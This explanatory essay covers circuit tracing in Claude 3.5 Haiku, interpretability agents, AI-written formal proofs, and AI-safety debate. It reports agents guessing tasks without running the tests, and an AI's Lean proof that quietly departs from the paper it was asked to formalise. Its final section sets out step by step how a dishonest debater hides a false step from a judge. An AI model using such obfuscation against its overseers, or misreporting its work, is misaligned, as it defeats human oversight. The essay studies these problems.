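A language model's neurons are units that each add up their inputs and pass on a result. Most of them respond to many unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. This makes neurons hard to interpret individually. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a way around this problem in *Circuit Tracing*. They and others at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

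1. *Replace the neurons.* Each layer of the model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a group of neurons, which processes the information at each token. The researchers train a new set of units, the features, to reproduce what the neurons put out. Training also penalises active features, so that only a few respond to any one token.
2. *Correct the copy.* For one chosen prompt, they add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also fix attention at the values it had in the original model.
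3. *Draw the influences.* They draw an arrow from each active feature to every later feature it affects.
4. *Prune the graph.* They remove the features and arrows that contribute little to the answer.
5. *Label and group the features.* They read texts that activate each feature, give it a name, and merge features that do the same job. For instance, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but in a prompt about an acronym all that matters is that it starts with D.
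6. *Test the account.* They strengthen or weaken features in the original model and see whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts.

An arrow's strength is the activity of the feature it starts from multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, the arrow has a strength of 2. A feature's total input is the sum of the strengths of all the arrows that enter it.

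To decide what to prune, the researchers ignore the signs of the arrows and turn them into shares of each feature's input. Suppose half of the input to "Texas" comes from "Dallas", and 40 per cent of the input to "say Austin" comes from "Texas". The path from "Dallas" to "say Austin" through "Texas" then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If A is the table of all these shares, the total influence of every feature on every other, along paths of any length, is

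B = A + A² + A³ + …

For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues trained 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Even so, the graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Pruning the graph makes it easier to read but leaves more out, as their figures for one acronym prompt show. "Completeness" measures how much of the input to the important parts of the graph comes from features still in it.

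| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the usual setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. It might also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

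In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group that the researchers call "say a capital". Together, the "Texas" and "say a capital" features activate "say Austin". Other arrows go directly from "Dallas" to the answer, bypassing "Texas".

The researchers then changed the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the "California" features. When they replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with these, the model answered "Sacramento".

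This result supports the view that a short explanation can be enough. Someone who has read this graph knows which distant steps made the difference and can predict what happens if those steps change, while Susan, who has checked every step of a simulation, may not know which steps mattered. *ADAG* (2026) reports a very similar two-step circuit in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the account may apply beyond Haiku.

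The method can also correct people's guesses. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to improvise each line of rhyming verse until the last word. Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the line began, and suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a line ending in "habit". They found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

### What the graph leaves out

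Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even these examples describe only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic said it took a person a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

Each graph explains one token. At three hours per graph, the 500-token answer would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work, which is far less than 28 million careers. But if the success rate stayed the same, the researcher would have a satisfying account of only about 125 of the tokens. The graphs would also get harder to read as the text grew longer.

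Some of the gaps have known causes. The method holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because a feature marked the text after "(B)", but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

The error nodes hide other mechanisms. In one test, the researchers scrambled the letters of a request for malware, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what caused the refusal.

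The graph also includes only active features, but the explanation may depend on an inactive one. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model makes up an answer about someone with a familiar name, a researcher has to notice that these features are missing from the graph.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

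An explanation is *faithful* if it describes how the network actually works. Matching the network's output is not enough, because two procedures can reach the same answer in different ways. The corrected copy of Haiku matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt, but only because the error nodes correct every difference. Without correction, the best copy of a smaller model agreed with the original on the next token in half of the cases Ameisen and colleagues tried, which excluded the easy cases where the original was very confident.

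Researchers can test faithfulness by changing one part and checking what happens to the others. Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph and the effect of switching the earlier one off. The corrected copy predicted the effects of a change fairly well one layer later, but its errors grew over further layers.

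Their addition example shows that a successful explanation can still be incomplete. Haiku computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths. Some estimate the size of the sum, and another finds its last digit from 6 + 9. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had taken the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

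These tests are also somewhat easy to pass. The researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, and they pick the range of layers where the change has the largest effect. Their procedure guarantees that some effects on features inside that range will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

In a second kind of test, researchers check whether the circuit is sufficient. They switch off everything outside it, usually by replacing each part's activity with an average, and see whether the model can still do the task. The result can depend on which text they use to compute the average. If they use only prompts about state capitals, the parts outside the circuit will still carry the information that the answer is a capital. Averaging over ordinary training text removes this information.

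*Causal scrubbing* uses an even stricter test. If an explanation claims that a part of the network represents only the state, replacing that part's activity on the Dallas prompt with its activity on a prompt about Houston should work just as well. Researchers make all the swaps that the explanation allows and see whether performance drops. Those who want complete understanding also test a feature's written description by using it to predict the feature's activity and putting the predictions into the network. They admit that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests they can devise, so they measure progress with weaker ones.

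Labels need testing because they can fit every example a researcher has seen and still be wrong. Someone who saw the second unit of the seven-parameter network respond to the inputs 1, 1 but not to 0, 0 might label it "the first input is 1". Only the inputs 1, 0 would reveal the mistake. Ameisen and colleagues made a similar mistake with Haiku when they first thought a feature detected any sum ending in 5, because a 5 came next in the texts they had read. The feature actually detects a 6 added to a 9. They could correct the label by trying all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so a wrong label for a "harmful request" feature would be much harder to find.

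### Training networks to be easier to read

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained new networks in which most of the weights are zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so there are fewer influences to trace.

One of their circuits determines whether to close a piece of text in a computer program with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes the two types. An attention step uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type.

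An earlier circuit, published in 2022, shows how GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It has 26 attention heads, the units that make up attention, each with 64 channels, for a total of 1,664 channels, and it leaves out the neurons. The sparse networks handle tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand a whole circuit in a day. These circuits also pass the stricter sufficiency test, which uses averages over all the training text.

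The comparison makes the new method look a little better than it is, because OpenAI's researchers built networks to be readable, while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing network. A random neuron in a sparse network is also much harder to interpret than one in the published circuits.

The main drawback is that a network of a given size performs worse when more of its weights are set to zero. A larger network makes up some of the loss, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and a trillion-parameter model has at least ten thousand times as many.

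Supporters hope to understand a small language model completely, find patterns that recur in larger ones, and perhaps link a sparse network to an existing model for one narrow task. They don't expect to train the largest models to be sparse.

### Handing the analysis to AI agents

If each graph takes a person several hours, AI systems might do the work faster. To automate the labelling, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a language model write four or five variations on a prompt, changing the city or state but not the rest of the sentence. A program then detects which features respond to which change. *ADAG* automatically groups features by their influences and has a language model describe each group.

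AI agents can go further and design their own experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.1 which parts made up six circuits that people had already explained, and asked it to work out what each part did. It made about 14 tool calls per part. GPT-5 then compared Claude's descriptions with the published ones.

The agent seemed to do nearly as well as the human experts, but Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust that result:

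- *The published answers could be wrong.* Experts had described one attention head as looking at the previous token. In 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time.
- *The agent already knew one of the answers.* When the researchers simply asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit, it listed the heads and their jobs from memory. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering it.
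- *The experiments made little difference to the score.* Claude did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and answered at once, with no chance to test its ideas.

The researchers mixed the experimental results for this circuit with shuffled ones to see how much Claude relied on memory. Claude's accuracy fell substantially only when shuffled results made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture. So Claude must have used the evidence to some extent, but memory may have helped it when the evidence was poor.

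They also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small, the experts' groups scored 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. But the test only checks how heads are grouped, so a correct group can still have the wrong label.

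In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem of memory by using 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. The networks' circuits have 163 parts in all. For each part, an agent observed its activity, proposed a role and wrote code to test the idea. The agent then chose one of five role labels, described the part in words and said what the whole circuit did. Two language models scored the descriptions, and the lower score was used.

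Khan and colleagues also tried three of the agents on ten parts of a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model.

| Agent | Right role label | Right account of the task | Code that ran without error | Parts of the Llama circuit fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
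| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | not tried |

The scores for role labels overstate the agents' ability, since an agent that called every part a "mapper", the most common role, would have been right 44 per cent of the time. The agents did worse on written descriptions, where the best scored only 0.59 out of 1. Gemini gave the best accounts of the small networks but was wrong about seven of the ten parts in Llama. It often mistook a signal that only correlated with the answer for one that caused it. Ten parts are a small sample, but the reversal is a reason to doubt rankings based on artificial networks.

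An agent could also give a correct answer without testing it. On 31 of the circuits, Khan and colleagues compared their system with Claude Code, a general programming agent that used the same model but had no prescribed method. The two systems described the task correctly equally often. But Claude Code changed something inside the network in only 15 cases, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

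The agents' ideas usually fitted what they had observed. The agents failed more often at the next stage, when they designed tests that missed part of the claim or wrote code that didn't run. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend using them as assistants and keeping their failed tests visible to a human researcher. Someone still has to judge whether each test was fair.

### How complete the explanation has to be

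Critics of the ambitious aim point out that a model has learned more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. A more modest aim would be for a person to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. Even that may require almost as much knowledge, because she has to check that no other part of the network makes her answer false.

Such parts do exist. The circuit in Llama has backup heads that can do the work of others, so switching off a head may change little even if that head normally matters. Near the end of the Dallas computation, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that makes the answer "Austin" less likely just when the model is about to give it, and they aren't sure what the feature is for.

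A partial explanation can still establish that a model does something. If the regulator in Zednik's example found a circuit that turned an applicant's postcode into a guess about ethnicity, and changing that circuit altered the bank's decisions, she would have good evidence of discrimination whatever the rest of the network did. Failing to find such a circuit would be much weaker evidence that the model was fair. Lindsey and colleagues likewise think their method could easily miss the computation that matters when it is used to search for deception or hidden goals.

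## Whether a proof nobody has read gives knowledge

People can ask whether a computation's result counts as knowledge even when nobody has a short explanation of the computation. Mathematicians have argued about this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Appel and Haken showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that no such map could contain any of them. Duede and Davey (2024) report in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that this took more than a month of computing.

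The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He thought a proof should convince people, be open to formal statement, and be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it from beginning to end. His argument about the four colour theorem has four steps:

1. No person has surveyed the computer's part of the proof, and no person could.
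2. Mathematicians who accept the theorem therefore also rely on the claim that carefully written programs reliably give true results.
3. That claim is about a piece of equipment, and only experience can support it.
4. So people know the theorem in the way they know the result of an experiment, and not by reasoning alone.

Tymoczko accepted the theorem, but he asked what mathematicians would do if a supercomputer produced a proof that arithmetic contradicts itself, and the proof was too long for anyone to understand. Most would probably suspect a computer error, just as a physicist suspects a fault in a detector that gives an impossible reading.

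### Three replies

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof. A proof is still a proof when a student can't follow it, and how much people can survey depends on the reader. On this view, Appel and Haken introduced a new way of checking proofs but didn't change the concept of proof. Teller seems right about the concept, but his reply doesn't answer Tymoczko's third step, because the new way of checking still depends on equipment.

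Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that the proof of the four colour theorem relies on empirical evidence, but denied that this was new. Someone who adds a column of figures by hand also trusts that she has made no mistake, and her only evidence is that she usually gets sums right. If relying on such evidence makes the four colour theorem empirical, much of traditional mathematics is empirical too.

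Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that relying on a computer need not be empirical, because it can resemble relying on memory. A mathematician working on a proof may use a smaller result she remembers proving that morning, without testing her memory first or mentioning it in the published proof. Burge concluded that people may trust what they remember unless they have a reason for doubt, and that their knowledge still rests on the mathematics. He defended trust in what other people say in a similar way. Duede and Davey explain that Appel and Haken's program went through the cases just as Appel and Haken would have, and that the two mathematicians could in principle have said at any moment what it was doing.

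Burge contrasted this with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. If the genius has usually been right, people have evidence that the next claim is right, but they don't share the genius's reasons for it.

The comparison with memory may be too generous to computers, since people have reasons to doubt them. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely traced inconsistent results about prime numbers to division errors in Intel's Pentium chip. Anyone who knows this should run an important calculation on a second machine, and their confidence will then depend partly on the second result, much as Tymoczko said. Still, he and Burge agree that people know the theorem. They disagree about what kind of knowledge it is, which matters less to someone who only wants to use the result.

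### What human readers have missed

Proofs that people can read have also been wrong. Mathematicians thought they had a proof of the four colour theorem in 1879, and a second followed a year later. According to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*, both proofs were flawed, and it was eleven years before Percy Heawood exposed the error in the first.

Appel and Haken's proof had long sections meant to be checked by hand. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to check the proof and soon gave up. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had verified even those sections. They instead produced a new proof with 633 arrangements, again using a computer.

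The classification of finite simple groups is a purely human example. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, and Daniel Gorenstein, who led the effort, put its length at about 15,000 pages. At 20 pages a day, one person would need three working years to read it. In the early 1980s, Gorenstein announced that the proof was complete, but one part depended on an unfinished manuscript about "quasithin" groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed this gap in 2004 with more than 1,200 further pages.

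The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a grocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof consisting of about 300 pages and some three gigabytes of programs and data. Twelve referees worked on it for several years, then reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof anyway in 2005.

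In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proof is a social process, and that this is why mathematicians trust theorems whose proofs few of them have read. Mathematicians explain a new proof to each other, look for mistakes, simplify it and use the theorem in their own work, and their confidence grows as the proof survives. De Millo and colleagues thought that formal proofs about computer programs could never earn trust this way, because they would be so long and dull that nobody would want to discuss them.

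In a 2009 blog post called *the four color theorem*, Richard Lipton wrote that he tended to believe Appel and Haken, though not from first-hand knowledge. He knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming, and he admired Haken for insisting that earlier mathematicians had done four-fifths of the work. This is an honest description of how a busy expert forms an opinion, but it is weak evidence that the proof is right about 1,834 arrangements of regions.

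### Two hundred terabytes

The numbers 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple, because 3² + 4² = 5². Ronald Graham asked whether someone could colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

A person can check that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured with two colours so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. Heule and colleagues published such a colouring, and checking its roughly 9,500 triples at ten seconds each takes less than a week. Proving that no such colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825 means ruling out more than 10^2355 colourings. A program did this by splitting the problem into about a million cases and running for two days on 800 processors. The proof it wrote fills almost 200 terabytes. At 2,000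 characters a page and a page a minute, reading it would take about 17,000 careers.

Each line of such a proof is a new rule about colours, and a separate program checks it by supposing that the rule is false and following the consequences. An example is the rule "if 3 and 4 are red, then 12 and 13 are not both blue". If it were false, 3 and 4 could be red while 12 and 13 were blue. Then 5 would have to be blue, because otherwise 3, 4 and 5 would all be red. But 5, 12 and 13 also form a triple, and they would then all be blue, so the rule must hold.

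Anyone can follow that step, and the other lines need the same kind of reasoning, though often with many more consequences. Heule and colleagues' checker confirmed them all. Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later confirmed the result with a checker they had proved correct using a proof assistant. They also proved that the colouring rules given to the solver correctly expressed Graham's question.

### What a proof assistant leaves people to check

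A person or an AI system writes a formal proof in fairly large steps, and the proof assistant expands them into elementary ones. A small program called the *kernel* then accepts or rejects each elementary step. A fault in the rest of the software may prevent a valid proof from being accepted, but it should not cause the kernel to accept an invalid one.

Even 2 + 2 = 4 has a proof of this kind. Suppose the definitions build numbers from 0 by repeatedly taking the next number, and define addition by two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + next(b) = next(a + b). Since 2 is next(1) and 1 is next(0), the kernel can work out:

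2 + 2 = next(2 + 1) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = next(3) = 4

Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner finished a formal proof of the four colour theorem in 2005, based on Robertson's version. Hales led a team that finished a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2014, after eleven years. One of the proof assistants his team used, HOL Light, has a kernel of fewer than 500 lines. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so neither team had to rewrite its proof as a probabilistically checkable proof and sample it.

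People still have to trust or inspect three things:

- *The kernel.* A bug could let a false step through. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that programmers have written versions of the kernel for Lean, now the best-known proof assistant, in several languages, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. The hardware and the software that reads the files could also fail.
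- *The statement.* The kernel confirms that the proof establishes whatever stands at the top of the file. Someone has to confirm that this is the theorem people wanted.
- *The definitions.* Ordinary words can have unexpected formal meanings. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 if both are natural numbers, and 1/0 is 0 by convention. A careless definition can also make a theorem empty. "Every even prime above 2 is a perfect square" is true, because there are no such primes.

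People can read a theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, which is far less work than reading the proof. But a definition may depend on dozens of others, so reading the statement alone is not enough.

### Proofs that AI systems write

Duede and Davey apply Burge's argument to AI. They imagine a neural network that has learned to tell which maps four colours can colour, and has never been wrong. If it approves all of Appel and Haken's cases, mathematicians have good evidence but don't know why it approved them. The network is in the position of Burge's genius. By contrast, Duede and Davey think people can gain mathematical knowledge when an AI system writes a formal proof and a program that people understand checks it, even if both the AI system and its proof are too complex for people to follow.

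On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, on 372 families of problems. The company had tried roughly 4,000 problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs.

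A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two needed. OpenAI also reworked 14 other papers. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit had found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error in the three withdrawn papers.

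Mathematicians disagreed about the release. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but worried about the majority that had no Lean proof. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", while Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the start of a new era. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that anyone who had proved the release's result related to the Riemann hypothesis would deserve an instant Fields Medal. More than two dozen Fields medalists had already signed an open letter warning that the AI industry's race to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics.

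In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University writes that a colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible and, as a journal editor, would have thrown it away. The theorem in such a paper may still be sound if it has a Lean proof, but without one nobody has verified it, because the only possible checkers are readers who can't follow it.

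### When the paper and the code differ

A valid Lean proof does not necessarily confirm the paper that comes with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example. The claim is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty written proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this product is −1 while p(x) is 1. When a user asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead, and Lean accepted it.

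Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a famous result. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, and released both a paper and Lean code. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the closest estimate in the code needs five. Elsewhere the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments.

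Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem is probably correct, but referees need to check the paper separately. Hales's formal proof also followed a revised argument rather than his original text, although his team had written out the revision for people to read.

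Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, a problem they show is harder than predicting whether any given program will stop. This result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent experts from comparing one paper with one file, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how far the count of prime numbers differs from its expected value. He released the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A Claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 20 pages a day, one person would need a 50-year career to read them.

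Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Torres notes that their checks matched four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted eight days earlier. Buzzard asked whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians mean, whether Lean accepts the files without errors, whether those files prove that theorem, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel.

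People could check the statement by reading it, because Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is short. In words, if the Riemann zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The statement has to exclude 1 explicitly because a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, and the zeta function has no natural value at 1.

HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports, in Japanese, that Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files and ran independently written checkers. One accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. He also confirmed that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms, and so did not assume the hypothesis itself.

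James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99 per cent certain of the proof, about as certain as Hales's referees had been of his after years of reading. This time, people applied the social process that De Millo and colleagues described to a few lines of definitions and a handful of small programs, and it took a day. This looks like an improvement in verification, since several independent kernels checked every step, which no group of referees has done for the classification.

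### Which results people came to understand

Alpöge himself can't yet explain the whole proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes him as writing that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended the release and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin. Maynard said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why it was true.

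Earlier cases give mixed evidence about how long such an explanation might take.

| Result | Formal proof | What people could explain later |
|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem, 1976 | 2005 | The overall strategy; known proofs still leave hundreds of cases to a computer |
| Finite simple groups, early 1980s | One major part, 2012 | Specialists understand the parts, and a team has been publishing a shorter proof since 1994 |
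| Kepler conjecture, 1998 | 2014 | A clearer strategy, still with heavy computation |
| Pythagorean triples, 2016 | 2017 | Why each case fails, but not why the limit is 7,824 |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | 2026, released with the announcement | Alpöge has promised a readable account |

The classification differs from the other proofs because people wrote every part of it and understood their own parts, even while the whole had a gap. The triples proof is the clearest case of a proof that has been verified but not understood. There may be no deeper reason why the limit is 7,824, in which case the explanation is the million cases themselves, which nobody can hold in mind.

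It is harder to judge whether the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture have proofs short enough for people to check. Duede and Davey wrote that, even after half a century of work, nobody had a proof of the four colour theorem that people can check without a computer. But in 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved the eight-dimensional version of Kepler's ball-packing problem with a proof of about twenty pages, so a long proof for one problem doesn't show that related problems lack short ones.

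AI systems may shorten the wait if people can read their proofs. An earlier OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* reports that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. For another 2026 result, on the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, OpenAI had a 1,147-page written proof and about a million lines of Lean. A committee of five physicists confirmed that the code addressed the right problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Reading it at 20 pages a day would take less than three months, so its length alone can't be what stopped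 them from understanding it.

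## Whether an error can hide among steps that all look sound

A proof assistant can check any argument in its formal language, but few arguments about medicine, law or engineering come in that form, so people have to judge the steps themselves. Factored cognition and debate both assume that if the conclusion is false, at least one step is false and somebody can point to it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, meaning one that certainly contains a false step that neither side can identify.

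Researchers found the problem of obfuscated arguments while people debated physics questions in front of judges who knew little physics. Judges had to pass a short test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. Dishonest debaters could at first avoid precise answers or use a word in two senses, so the researchers tightened the rules. Debaters had to make definite claims and, in each round, go on to examine one of them. If a word's meaning mattered later, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could be asked to explain it. Debaters could still make obfuscated arguments after all these changes and, as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, could do so for every physics question they had studied.

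Formal logic provides a way to hide an error among many steps. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that seems about 50 per cent likely to be true, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, "if A, then F" is false. If A is false, the claim "A" is false, and "if A, then F" counts as true in formal logic. So exactly one of her two claims is false, and nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true. She can then split each of these claims in a slightly different way. To defend "A", she picks another uncertain statement, B, and claims "if B, then A" and "if that conditional is true, then A is true". If A is true, both of these are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. She can split "if A, then F" and every later claim in the same way. Each round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one false, so after seven rounds,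 counting the first, she has 128 claims, of which one is false.

### A hundred steps and one mistake

Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer with 100 steps. Her conclusion depends on all of them, and one is false. Bob knows the answer is wrong because he solved the problem another way, but he can't find the false step. When the judge asks which step is false, he can only say that each has a 1 per cent chance. The judge picks a step at random, and that step is very probably correct.

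Now suppose that Alice is honest and all 100 steps are true. A dishonest Bob can still say the same thing. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or flawed, and has checked 50 steps without finding a mistake, the judge should still see a one in three chance that it is flawed.

Even checking all 100 steps may not show whether an argument is flawed. If the judge gets one step in 50 wrong, she will reject about two steps of a sound argument and three of the flawed one. Honest debaters had this problem in the physics debates. Two of their arguments had around 30 parts each, with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement about a final step was between probabilities of about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought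 was probably unreasonable.

### Knowing that a number has factors without finding them

Bob's position may seem odd, since he knows that a mistake exists but can't find it. Prime numbers provide a clear example. If 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. A person can work out the remainder by hand:

- 2^6 is 64.
- 2^12 is 64 × 64 = 4,096, which is 45 × 91 + 1, so it leaves a remainder of 1.
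- 2^90 is 2^12 multiplied by itself seven times over, times 2^6, so it leaves a remainder of 64.

So the calculation shows that 91 is not prime, but it doesn't find the factors, 7 and 13. Computers use better versions of this test on numbers with hundreds of digits, which nobody knows how to factor quickly.

Barnes and Christiano use as an example RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. An honest debater runs a test that shows it isn't prime, and proves that the test is reliable. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but to keep identifying the false one as the debater splits the range again and again, an opponent would have to be able to factor RSA-2048. A judge who chose a part of the range at random after each split would find the error only by landing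 on one particular number among about 10^308.

In this case, the honest debater could probably still win by explaining that factoring is hard and testing for primes is easy. Finding no mistake in a short proof about an easy problem is good evidence that the proof is sound, but failing to find a factor is hardly evidence that none exists. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't expect this trick to work, but they worry about arguments in which the difference is harder to explain. A physicist may distrust an argument because similar approaches have turned out messy before, but she can't easily turn that experience into steps a layperson could judge.

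### Why the theorems on debate still hold

All of this is consistent with the theorems on debate. The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, and a perfect player could factor RSA-2048. In cross-examination, Bob only has to repeat the computation, but Alice must write out every step.

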